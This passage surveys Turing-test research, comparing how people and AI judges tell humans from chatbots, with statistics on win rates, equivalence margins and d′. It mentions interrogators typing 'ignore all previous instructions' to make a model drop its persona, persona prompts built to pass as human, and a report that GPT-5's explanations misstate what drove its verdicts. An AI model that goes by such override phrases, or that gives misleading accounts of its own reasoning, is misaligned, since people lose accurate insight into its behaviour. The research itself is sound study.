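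Extra time may still have helped the interrogators. Two of the machines appeared in both studies with online workers, and both did worse in the longer one: LLaMa fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be chance, but both together would be somewhat surprising. GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with online workers, although the model changed along with the time limit. The studies used different people at different times, and the later participants may have had more experience with chatbots. Randomly assigning interrogators to 5 or 15 minutes with the same machines would show whether the extra time helped.

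### Imitating a particular person

Passing for a generic young introvert is easier than passing for someone the interrogator knows. Researchers at the University of Illinois tested the harder task in *Who are you?*, using a GPT-style chat system with access to one man's messages. Their test, the Personal Imitation Game, has three participants who know one another. An interrogator chats in one room with a *target*, who behaves naturally, and an *impersonator*, who pretends to be the target.

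The players spend up to ten minutes discussing a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They may not ask personal questions unrelated to the problem, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday?" would end the game at once.

The researchers first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three played three rounds each, so everyone was interrogator, target and impersonator once. If the interrogator identified the target, the two of them won $5 each. Otherwise the impersonator won $10. Impersonators fooled the interrogator in 13 of 30 rounds (43%). This baseline, like the one in Turing's man-woman game, comes from people pretending to be someone else.

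The machine impersonated one of the researchers. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations over ten years. For every reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 most relevant excerpts and added them to the prompt, along with his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. It then waited at least ten seconds and typed at 40 words a minute. Its replies took about 25 seconds, close to the human median of 26.

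Twenty of the man's friends played without knowing a machine was involved. In 10 rounds, the machine competed with a friend who was also imitating the man, and interrogators picked the machine as the real man 7 times. In another 20 rounds, it competed with the man himself, and interrogators picked him 13 times. He had to keep two of these conversations going at once, which may have made him a little less convincing as himself.

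The machine caused errors in 7 of 20 rounds (35%), against 43% for human impersonators. These results are too uncertain to show whether it met Turing's criterion, because the interval for the difference runs from about 33 points worse than people to about 19 points better, and the two sets of games involved different friends and targets. The researchers rightly treat their results as a demonstration of the method.

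### Why "no different from chance" is not equality

Neither of the machine's results differs significantly from chance, but this doesn't show that friends couldn't tell the machine from the man. Friends picked correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 82%. That is compatible both with guessing and with spotting the machine four times out of five.

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if interrogators were guessing. Small studies rarely produce results surprising enough to rule out guessing. If a machine passes whenever guessing can't be ruled out, testing it on fewer people makes it more likely to pass.

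To show that two rates are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Suppose they decide in advance that anything within 10 points of 50% is close enough. They can then claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies between 40% and 60%. (The usual procedure takes a 90% interval, which amounts to one test at the 5% level against each end of the range.)

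Twenty rounds could never meet this standard. Even a perfect 10–10 split has a 90% interval of about 33% to 67%. If interrogators really are guessing, the number of rounds that gives researchers an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 0.25}{0.10^2}\approx 214.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success, and the 0.25 from the variance of a coin flip. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many rounds, or nearly 860.

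Jones and Bergen had enough games for a useful equivalence test. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 139 of 247, which gives a 90% interval of about 51% to 61%. The interval extends just above the upper limit of 60%, so the result doesn't establish equivalence within 10 points. But winning more than half its games shouldn't count against a machine in a Turing test, so only the lower limit of 40% should matter for a pass. Researchers call this one-sided version a test of non-inferiority. LLaMa passes it when both groups are counted together, but not among students alone, where it won 49 of 108 games and the interval runs from about 38% to 53%. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt passes easily in both groups.

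The ELIZA check guards against inattentive judges, but it can't make up for a small number of games, so it doesn't replace this kind of analysis.

The margin depends on how the result will be used. A difference of 10 points may not matter to someone who wants to know whether chatbots can pass as human in casual conversation, while a difference of 2 points could be useful to a company that screens millions of accounts for bots. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one to fit them.

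### Speech and group conversations

Machines did much worse in a recent test of speech. In *HUMAN OR MACHINE?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 speakers talked in a recording studio with nine systems that listen and reply aloud. In an online game, 397 participants then heard these recordings, mixed with conversations between people, and judged whether the second speaker was human. In English, the most convincing system had a pass rate of 31%, against 87% for people. In Chinese, the best system's rate was 23%, against 70% for people. Under the bell-curve model above, the English pass rates would correspond to a win rate of about 13% for the system.

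The listeners identified the machines even though they had less to go on than Jones and Bergen's interrogators. They heard clips of 20 to 60 seconds and couldn't ask anything. Li and colleagues also removed some clues by discarding recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, evening out the pauses and the volume, and leaving out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems couldn't yet imitate.

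The voice seems to be part of the reason. Li and colleagues also had speech synthesisers read out scripts, some lightly edited from real conversations, and the best synthesiser had a pass rate of only 38%. Weak prompting may be another reason. The systems got a spoken instruction to play, for example, someone's mother or a taxi driver and not to mention their identity, whereas Jones and Bergen had chosen their persona prompt because it had succeeded in earlier games. The systems date from 2025, so the pass rates may be out of date.

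People could also detect machines in the "Turing Hotel", a group test that Di Maio and colleagues ran with 17 people and 19 AI agents. Four participants at a time chatted freely for three minutes, then each named those they believed to be human. Everyone was therefore both a judge and a witness, and nobody knew how many of the four were human.

Di Maio and colleagues report that people achieved 72% accuracy. They say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. However, they also give a separate accuracy for each AI model, which makes sense only if they scored each participant individually. If they did, 72% is much less impressive, because someone who called every participant a machine would have scored the same. Half of the participants whom people named as human were machines, so people mistook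 as many machines for humans as they correctly identified humans. The total number of errors (machines named as human plus humans missed) therefore equals the number of humans. Since 28% of the judgments were wrong, 28% of the participants judged must have been human.

The same figures are still evidence that people could tell humans from machines. They recognised 66% of the humans and, if the individual scoring is right, took only about 25% of the machines for human. The human rate is almost the same as in Jones and Bergen's two-party tests. The machines' low rate isn't surprising, since all four were small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion). Group conversation may also be harder for a machine, which has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't test a stronger model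 in the same group setting.

### How the human witnesses change the result

A machine's win rate depends on the human witnesses it competes against. Jones and Bergen gave participants course credit or a fixed payment, with no bonus for winning, so some witnesses may have made little effort. If a fifth of them barely tried and lost nine games out of ten, while the others were evenly matched with the machine, the machine would win 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of its games, almost exactly GPT-5's result in the 15-minute study. Low effort is a less plausible explanation for GPT-4.5's 73%, since nearly six in ten witnesses would have had to barely try.

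Paying witnesses to win, as the Personal Imitation Game did in its human rounds, would reduce the problem. Giving them better instructions would also be worthwhile, because the machines had a persona that had done well in earlier games, while the human witnesses had to work out for themselves how to seem human. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, the 73% mostly reflects good instructions. But some people might do worse with the persona, since a 50-year-old's attempt at teenage slang could look much like a machine's.

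Shared background may matter as well. All six machines in the table did worse against students than against online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Common ground can't fully explain the difference, because the students were more accurate with almost every kind of question they asked, including those unrelated to campus life. They may have been better interrogators, better witnesses, or both. Each group questioned only its own members, so the data don't show which. Having each group question the other would separate these explanations.

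Knowing the witness well doesn't always help the interrogator, because a close friend is also a better impersonator. In the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the group with the closest friendships guessed wrong all three times, while the next two closest groups were right every time. Nine rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how much a result could depend on which friends sign up.

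Judges' experience with AI may matter more in some settings than in others. In Li and colleagues' study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Perhaps experience helps people more with recognising a synthetic voice than a well-prompted text persona, though the two studies also measured familiarity differently.

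### Newer tests

The models in these live text tests date from 2025 or earlier. Their results can't simply be extended to newer models, which aren't necessarily better at passing as human. GPT-4o did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s when it lacked a suitable persona.

More recent work has mostly changed the task or the judge. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI agents and showed them to 1,916 human judges. The six tasks included conversation, captioning images and estimating colours. This range helps show where machines resemble people, but readers could learn little about conversation from an average over all six tasks.

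*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots tried to distinguish people from machines and identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. A score this low could mean that the AI participants imitated people very well, or that the chatbots called nearly everyone human. Checking how often the chatbots judged real people to be human would show which explanation is right.

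A recent video test also lacks the comparison with real people needed to interpret its result. The Chinese news portal 新浪网, in *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), reports that the American company Tavus tested its new Griffin-Lite model in one-minute video calls with 54 people. Twenty-six of them (48%) took it for a real person, compared with 2.4% for the previous system. Tavus describes this as the first pass of a "video Turing test".

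The improvement is striking, even with a 95% interval of 35% to 61%. But it is premature to call the result a pass without knowing how often callers would accept a real person on the same kind of call. The bell-curve model would put Griffin-Lite's win rate at about 12% if callers accepted people 95% of the time, but close to 50% if they had become so suspicious that they accepted people only half the time.

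## Judging fixed texts and transcripts

Hayes and Ford objected that a machine can pass simply because its judges miss the difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran into this problem in a Turing test in Finnish. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and couldn't decide in the other three. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, and they note that low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the machine mimicked humans skilfully or the judges judged poorly.

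Fixed texts can help, because researchers can show the same text to any number of judges. If people fail to identify the author but a computer program succeeds, the text contains a clue that people missed. If every judge fails, the text may contain no clue.

### Reading instead of asking

Someone who reads a transcript can't choose the questions or follow up a suspicious reply, and usually can't see how long the witness took to answer. An early comparison suggested that these limits greatly reduce accuracy. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), live interrogators were right 64.8% of the time and readers of their transcripts only 48.6%, though the two groups came from different populations.

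Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the comparison with a single population. Students played 616 live games, and 50 other participants each read 50 of the transcripts. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%. The difference was not significant, but the reported test statistic is compatible with readers being anywhere from roughly 13 points worse to 5 points better. The readers recognised people about as well as the interrogators did, and their small shortfall came from games with machines. They judged GPT-4o with its best persona to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people, so a persona that fools interrogators can also fool readers.

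The 2025 preprint of Zhang and colleagues' *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports a much larger difference. People who read finished conversations recognised the machine's side only 47% of the time, while live interrogators told GPT-3.5 from a person every time. This was partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes said it was an AI program. When the researchers switched to a LLaMa model with its safeguards disabled, the interrogators made some mistakes.

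The two studies also gave their readers different material. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, readers could use the answers to questions an interrogator had asked to expose a machine. The conversations in the preprint were chats about subjects like sport and films, in which nobody was trying to work out who was a machine. Readers who can't ask their own questions are probably at a large disadvantage only when nobody else has asked good ones.

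### Information in the text and its use by the judge

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that an ordinary Turing test conflates. *Encoding* is how much information about its source a text contains, *readout* is how well a judge uses that information, and *meta-readout* is how accurately the judge can explain that use. When a judge fails because of poor readout, another judge might succeed with the same text, but no other judge could do better if the cause is poor encoding.

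The texts were answers to questions about the Strange Stories, which psychologists use to test whether someone understands deception, irony and misunderstandings. Each judge read a story and two answers to the same question, one by a person and one by a model. Half of the judges had to pick the person's answer, and the other half had to pick the model's. The researchers used only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify an author who had misunderstood the story.

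In the first experiment, 1,904 people judged 119 pairs of human and GPT-4 answers. In the second, another 1,920 people judged 120 pairs of new human answers and GPT-5 answers. Each person made one choice, rated their confidence and explained how they had decided. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each also judged the pairs that contained its own answers. The models were not told to sound human, so the study shows how recognisable their ordinary writing is, not how well they can imitate people.

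### Sensitivity, or d′

The study measures judges by their sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". In the bell-curve model used earlier for pass rates, d′ is the distance between the average impression that people make and the average impression that machines make, in standard deviations. For a judge who sees one witness at a time,

$$d'=z(p_H)-z(p_M),$$

where $p_H$ and $p_M$ are the pass rates of people and machines, and $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With the pass rates from Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, 67% for people and 54% for GPT-4, d′ is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. A judge who says "human" equally often to people and machines scores 0, whether that is half the time or nine times out of ten. This makes d′ more informative than a machine's pass rate, which rises if judges simply become readier to say "human".

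For a judge who sees a person's text and a machine's text together and doesn't favour either position, the earlier calculation of win rates leads to the usual formula for the probability of a correct choice:

$$p_{\text{correct}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(p_{\text{correct}}).$$

Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ differently. They take the rates at which judges choose the first answer when it is right and when it is wrong, then subtract the $z$ values without dividing by √2. For a judge with no preference for either position, these rates are $p$ and $1-p$, so d′ equals $2z(p)$ and the probability of a correct choice is $\Phi(d'/2)$. Their d′ of 1.36 for people who had to pick out GPT-4's answer therefore means about Φ(0.68) = 75% correct, whereas the usual formula would give 83%.

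All the results in the table use this conversion. The percentages for GPT-4 as judge also correct for its strong tendency to choose the first answer.

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Answer to pick | d′ | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | the model's | 1.36 | 75% |
| People | GPT-4 | the person's | 1.10 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the model's | 0.79 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the person's | −1.11 | 30% |
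| People | GPT-5 | the model's | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | the person's | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the model's | 2.09 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the person's | 2.01 | 84% |

GPT-5's true accuracy was probably closer to 90%. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair, from only four judgements in each order, and their correction for extreme rates counts four out of four as 90%. A judge who made no mistakes would get a d′ of 2.56, so GPT-5 was close to the maximum. The same correction lowers the estimates for people by about 3 points at most.

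### Why the judges' failures were failures of readout

Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 measured features of the texts, such as length and typing errors, to find out how much information the answers contained about their source. The classifier used no information about the stories, yet it identified the source in 98.3% of cases for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People who had to pick the human answer were right only about 55% of the time with GPT-5, so researchers running a Turing-style test of ordinary size might well have wrongly concluded that the answers were indistinguishable.

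The classifier learned from labelled examples, while each person made one choice without any practice, so comparing their scores would be an unfair way to rank people against the program. The classifier's success still shows that the information was in the texts, and GPT-5 also found it without labelled examples from the experiment. The classifier's result is a minimum estimate of that information, because the texts may contain clues that the 12 features don't measure.

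Newer models seem to write more like people. The classifier's accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 4.2 for GPT-4 and 2.9 for GPT-5 on the study's scale, a drop of about a third. People's average d′ fell by more than half, from 1.23 to 0.52. So the clues became weaker, and people also used a smaller share of the information that remained. The two experiments had different human writers and judges, which may account for some of the change.

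The question's wording also affected accuracy. Each pair contained one answer from a model and one from a person, so finding either one is logically the same task. Yet with GPT-5's answers, people were right about 65% of the time when asked to find the machine and 55% when asked to find the person. Interrogators in three-party Turing tests are normally asked to find the person, so their scores may understate their ability to tell the two apart.

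GPT-4 tended to pick its own answer whether the researchers asked it to find the AI's answer or the person's. It therefore scored above chance on the first version of the question and far below chance on the second. Guessing would have kept its score near 50%, so GPT-4 was responding to a real difference between the texts, but it misjudged which text the person had written. Reversing its answers on the second version would have made it right about 70% of the time.

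### Whether judges can explain their choices

Zhao and colleagues also compared what judges did with what they said they did. They first estimated how strongly each feature predicted the judges' choices, and in which direction. They then coded the written explanations for the same features, and calculated the agreement between the two sets of weights as

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

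where $a_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the choices and $b_i$ its weight in the explanations. The result is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the judges did the opposite of what they reported.

People scored about 0.63 in the first experiment. GPT-5 scored 0.30 in the second, significantly lower than the people who judged the same pairs. The features GPT-5 cited usually did influence its choices, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the one it gave. For example, its explanations listed more detail as a sign of a machine, but more detail actually made it more likely to choose "human". An accurate AI judge can therefore give a misleading account of how to spot a machine.

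The comparison probably overstates how well people know their own reasons. Each human judge gave one choice and one explanation, so the 0.63 describes the average of nearly two thousand people. Their average explanation can match their average behaviour even if many individuals were wrong about what swayed them.

### The same gap in other tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran 72,191 trials across three language tasks and three vision tasks. In each trial, a judge saw a single response (or conversation) and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers also trained classifiers on the responses. The table gives the preprint's rates of correct verdicts, with human responses before the slash and machine responses after it.

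| Task | People as judges | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% / 46% | 72% / 83% |
| Associating words | 58% / 47% | better than people |
| Conversing | 66% / 47% | 65% / 67% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% / 61% | worse than people |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% / 63% | 90% / 72% |
| Looking at an image (eye movements) | 63% / 50% | 79% / 80% |

The classifiers' results varied much more from task to task than those of the human judges, who averaged between 52% and 58% on every task. The human scores alone would make the machines seem uniformly good imitators. People were especially weak judges of eye movements. When the researchers laid someone's eye movements over the wrong image as a check, judges did no better than chance, so their failure to identify machines on this task is weak evidence about the machines.

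The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest system for people to detect in conversation and the easiest for the classifier. When Blenderbot talked to another AI system, readers judged it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they correctly judged the people in conversations between two humans (64%). The classifier worked from single sentences, so it may have detected patterns of wording that people overlook when they follow a whole conversation.

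The classifiers had trained on far more examples than people had, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave them only as many labelled examples as people received in a short training session, people did better at judging captions and colours, the two did about equally well on conversation, and the classifiers kept their lead on the other three tasks. Simple programs are therefore better judges than people partly because they get more training. A classifier also needs examples that resemble what it will judge. On AI systems missing from their training data, the classifiers still beat people at captions and word associations but did slightly worse on conversation.

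The study also found little correlation between how well models imitate people and how well they score on standard performance measures. For captions, those measures compare a model's wording with captions that people wrote. A model called GIT had a higher caption score than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. The study included only a handful of captioning models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, there is good reason to expect a weak one, because imitating people sometimes means repeating their mistakes. If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a model that correctly says "dog" will seem less human than one that makes the same mistake.

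### AI systems as judges

The idea of using a machine as the judge predates the language models that now make it practical. In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an "inverted" Turing test, in which the machine has to tell people from machines. He wanted to test "naive psychology", the everyday ability to recognise minds and attribute thoughts to them. A machine would pass if its judgements matched those of human judges, so one much more accurate than people would fail.

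*Inverse Turing Bench*, from June 2026, uses AI systems as judges. Each of its 557 pairs of transcripts comes from a single game in Jones and Bergen's live study, and the judge has to say which witness was the person. The table gives the accuracy of some of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.1% |
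| People | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% |

The human score appears to come from the original interrogators, who had the advantage of asking the questions. People were right 68.5% of the time when the machine had no persona prompt but only 39.9% of the time when it had one, so it is misleading to read the score as weak but positive ability.

The 39.9% is far enough below half that it is unlikely to be luck. People noticed a difference but took it as evidence for the wrong witness. The detector's results support this, since its accuracy was about the same with and without personas. GPT-4.5 therefore succeeded in the live study largely because people misinterpreted the evidence. The persona prompt changed how they interpreted the messages without making the messages statistically equivalent to human ones.

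Personas also reduced the language models' accuracy, from 95.8% to 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5.5. GPTZero avoids this problem because it relies on how predictable the wording is to a language model, not on whether the witness seems like a plausible student. The same method makes it weak against a machine that isn't a language model. It was right in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

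GPTZero was also more accurate when given a direct comparison, scoring 89.4% on pairs and 77.4% on single transcripts. In the bell-curve model, the single-transcript score corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, which should give about 86% on pairs, fairly close to the actual result. A detector's score on pairs will therefore overstate its accuracy in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a human text for comparison.

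None of this is good evidence that the best judges understand minds. *Inverse Turing Bench* points out that GPTZero did best without any apparent model of what people or machines think. Matching people's accuracy also wouldn't be enough to pass Watt's test, which requires comparing the machine's verdicts with people's pair by pair. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost the same as people, but two judges who are each right 55% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on only about half of the pairs.

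The best language-model judges are also newer than the models they judged. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1 date from 2024 and early 2025, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have learned from text that these models wrote. They might do worse against models as new as they are. Zhao's experiment partly eases this concern, because GPT-5 recognised answers from its own generation of models with high accuracy. But those answers were written without a persona, and the newer judges struggled when the models had one.

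### Why chatbots found only three machines in 98 tests

The October 2026 result that Agarwal reports seems to contradict these findings. A judge who guessed which of two participants was the machine in each test would have found about 49 machines. The seven chatbots found only three, so they were probably free to call any participant human, and usually did.

Under those conditions, a low count is compatible with some ability to tell people from machines. For example, when Opus 4.6 had to choose between a person and a machine with a persona, it was right 59% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32 under the usual formula. If a judge with that sensitivity called a participant a machine only when the evidence seemed overwhelming, it might catch 3% of the machines and mistake 1.4% of the people for machines. In 98 tests with one machine each, it would find about three machines.

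## The cues people use to identify machines

A cue helps a judge only if it differs between people and machines and the judge knows which way it differs. Jones and Bergen sorted interrogators' messages by strategy and their explanations by reason, then calculated how often interrogators were right when they used each strategy or gave each reason. A game could fall into several categories.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50% of games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, which is closer to what Turing had in mind, in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators used much rarer methods, such as saying something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typing a command like "ignore all previous instructions", which can make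 a language model drop its role. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

Making odd remarks may not make someone a better judge. The interrogators who thought of them may already have been good judges, and these strategies were rarely used, so their accuracy is uncertain. Jones and Bergen suggest teaching people the strategies, which would show whether they work.

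### Style and typos

Linguistic style was the most common reason for a verdict, appearing in 27% of explanations. For example, interrogators mentioned a typo or wording that seemed more natural.

Typos are a good sign of a human writer when nobody has told the model to make them. Zhao and colleagues found fewer typos in answers from both GPT-4 and GPT-5 than in people's answers. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found the same with two much older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family. In their study, which involved Google DeepMind, 30 people and the two models answered yes or no to moral and everyday dilemmas and explained why. New participants, about 77 for each model, then guessed who had written each answer and earned a small bonus for every correct guess. They were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one.

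Participants were more likely to judge an answer human if it was short, contained a typo or used the first person. All three cues were valid here, because the models wrote longer answers, rarely made mistakes and used "I" less often. The models also tended to repeat the question's wording ("it is not appropriate to..."), and participants noticed this too.

People use similar cues to recognise someone they know. In interviews after the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, most groups mentioned word choice and habits such as typos, unusual spellings and emojis. *Who are you?* didn't test whether interrogators who used these cues guessed better, so the interviews show only that the cues are popular.

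### Length and punctuation

Length used to be a strong cue. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier whose weights show how strongly each feature points to a person or a machine when the others stay the same. GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were longer than people's, with fewer typos and more redundancy. With GPT-5, the difference in length had largely disappeared, and dense punctuation and a lack of typos were more informative than before.

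The alignment measure from the previous section can also compare these weights with those that judges gave the same features. A score of 1 means that judges weighted every feature as they should have. With GPT-4's answers, judges scored 0.78 when asked to find the machine and 0.70 when asked to find the person. With GPT-5's answers, they scored only 0.62 and 0.35. They made little use of punctuation and typos, and still treated a long answer as a sign of a machine, which had been a sensible rule one model generation earlier.

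Length also explains GPT-4's strange results as a judge. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the machine or the person, which is why it did so badly at finding people.

### Conversational flow

In Jones and Bergen's games, 23% of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned the interaction itself, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions or a conversation that went smoothly. Some of the most accurate verdicts cited how a witness handled questions, for instance by always answering with another question.

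Friends who played against the machine in the Personal Imitation Game noticed similar problems. Six of the 20 mentioned repetitive phrasing, and one counted three messages that began "Yo bruh" and had the same format. Another was suspicious of a message that replied to everything at once, like "a big wrap-up paragraph". A third had called the other players incompetent and got no reaction, although the real man would have pushed back. The prompt may partly explain this, because it instructed the model to stay on topic. It also instructed the model not to repeat messages, but the phrasing was still repetitive.

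Cues like these take time to appear, since judges need more than one message to notice repetition. Zhang and colleagues found that live judges got better at detecting a LLaMa model as the number of exchanges grew. Length made little difference for people who only read finished conversations.

### Knowledge and ignorance

Few interrogators tested knowledge, but those who based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge were especially accurate. One judged a witness to be human because it "didn't know something that any AI should know". Zhang and colleagues suggest that technical questions about chemistry or physics can expose a machine because it discusses these subjects too easily.

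This cue is harder for people to fake than for machines to hide, because most people can't pretend to know chemistry they never learned. In one version of Zhang's live test, the human witnesses tried to pass as machines, and the judges still identified everyone correctly.

Jones and Bergen's persona prompt exploited people's tendency to treat ignorance as a sign of a human. It told the model that it did "not have expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend otherwise. Their accuracy figures average over all the machines, and only about half of the games involved a persona, so ignorance may be a much less reliable sign of a human when a model has this prompt.

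Knowledge of shared experiences can still help people tell a friend from a machine. One interrogator in the Personal Imitation Game recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The machine saw the same exchange but didn't engage with it. In another game, the machine brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the interrogator wasn't sure that his friend had even been to New York.

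### Emotion and personality

Some interrogators picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as the human because it seemed too unpleasant to be an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and others thought it was sarcastic. ELIZA follows fixed rules and cannot be sarcastic, but people now expect a machine to be a polite assistant, so a program too primitive to be polite can seem human. Inattention therefore doesn't fully explain ELIZA's 23% win rate, because some interrogators were reasoning sensibly from an idea of AI that didn't fit ELIZA.

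Judges who know the person being imitated can compare the machine's personality with that person's. Most groups in the Personal Imitation Game mentioned conscientiousness and extraversion. The machine copied the man's general manner but was less assertive, and one friend said the real man would have been "more proactive".

In speech, people often convey emotion through their voice rather than their words. Li and colleagues had people rate recordings on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and remembering what had been said, but did much worse on rhythm, intonation and emotional expression. They also rarely produced an "um" or an audible breath.

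### Timing

Researchers usually delay machines' replies to make their timing look human. Jones and Bergen's models waited one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, 0.03 seconds for each character of the message they were answering, and a random pause for "thinking". A 30-character reply to a 60-character message therefore took about 12 seconds before the thinking pause.

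Delaying a machine's replies seems to hide its speed from people. In the Personal Imitation Game, 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but none mentioned speed, even though the timing was a usable clue. The machine's delay was close to the human median and almost constant, while people's delays varied widely and averaged 35 seconds. A program could have detected that regularity from a few dozen messages.

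Zhang and colleagues also delayed their models' replies, but thought differences in timing and length might still have helped their judges. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses in their recordings. Because researchers tried to remove timing cues, these studies can't show how accurately timing would identify an ordinary chatbot.

### What judges say and what they do

Interrogators mentioned style in 27% of their explanations, but it may have influenced a larger or smaller share of their verdicts. Many couldn't explain their choice and wrote things like "can just tell".

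Zhao and colleagues found that people's explanations matched their choices fairly well when the machine's answers came from GPT-4. When the answers came from GPT-5 and people had to find the machine, the features they mentioned overlapped with the ones that predicted their choices no more than would be expected by chance. The overlap was still above chance when they had to find the person. So as the differences between the texts became subtler, people became less accurate and less aware of what they were relying on.

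GPT-5's explanations of its verdicts were misleading about tone and readability as well as level of detail. It described an analytical tone and high readability as signs of a machine, but treated them as signs of a person when judging.

### Flawed heuristics before ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that people look for the wrong things comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), which predates ChatGPT. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether AI had written self-descriptions like those in dating, job and Airbnb profiles. In the three main experiments, they were right only 50–52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, nor did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

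The people judging the profiles agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they weren't simply guessing. The table compares the features that made them suspect a machine with those that machine-written profiles actually had.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that people judged it machine-written | Odds that it was machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
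| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or rare word pairs | higher | lower |
| First-person words or family topics | lower | no clear difference |

People correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of machine-written text but gave them too little weight, and they took grammatical cues as evidence for the wrong source. Using the cues better would have helped only modestly. Jakesch and colleagues asked other people whether the profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without mentioning AI. A rule based only on these ratings identified the source 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged it directly.

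The flawed cues also made people easy to manipulate. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles people would consider human, then used those programs to select machine-written profiles. People judged the selected profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by real people. The language model was no more capable than before, but the selected outputs matched people's mistaken idea of human writing.

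These percentages are out of date because they describe short texts by old models and readers who had seen very little machine writing. But the same mechanism helped GPT-4.5 to be judged human more often than real people in conversation.

### People who are good at it

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, were far more optimistic about people's ability to identify machine writing. They collected magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words and had language models write articles with the same titles and subtitles. Of the first five people they hired to tell the human articles from the generated ones, four did about as well as chance. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all four did well on the same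 articles.

On average, these five experts correctly labeled 93% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. The four non-experts labeled 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The experts went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

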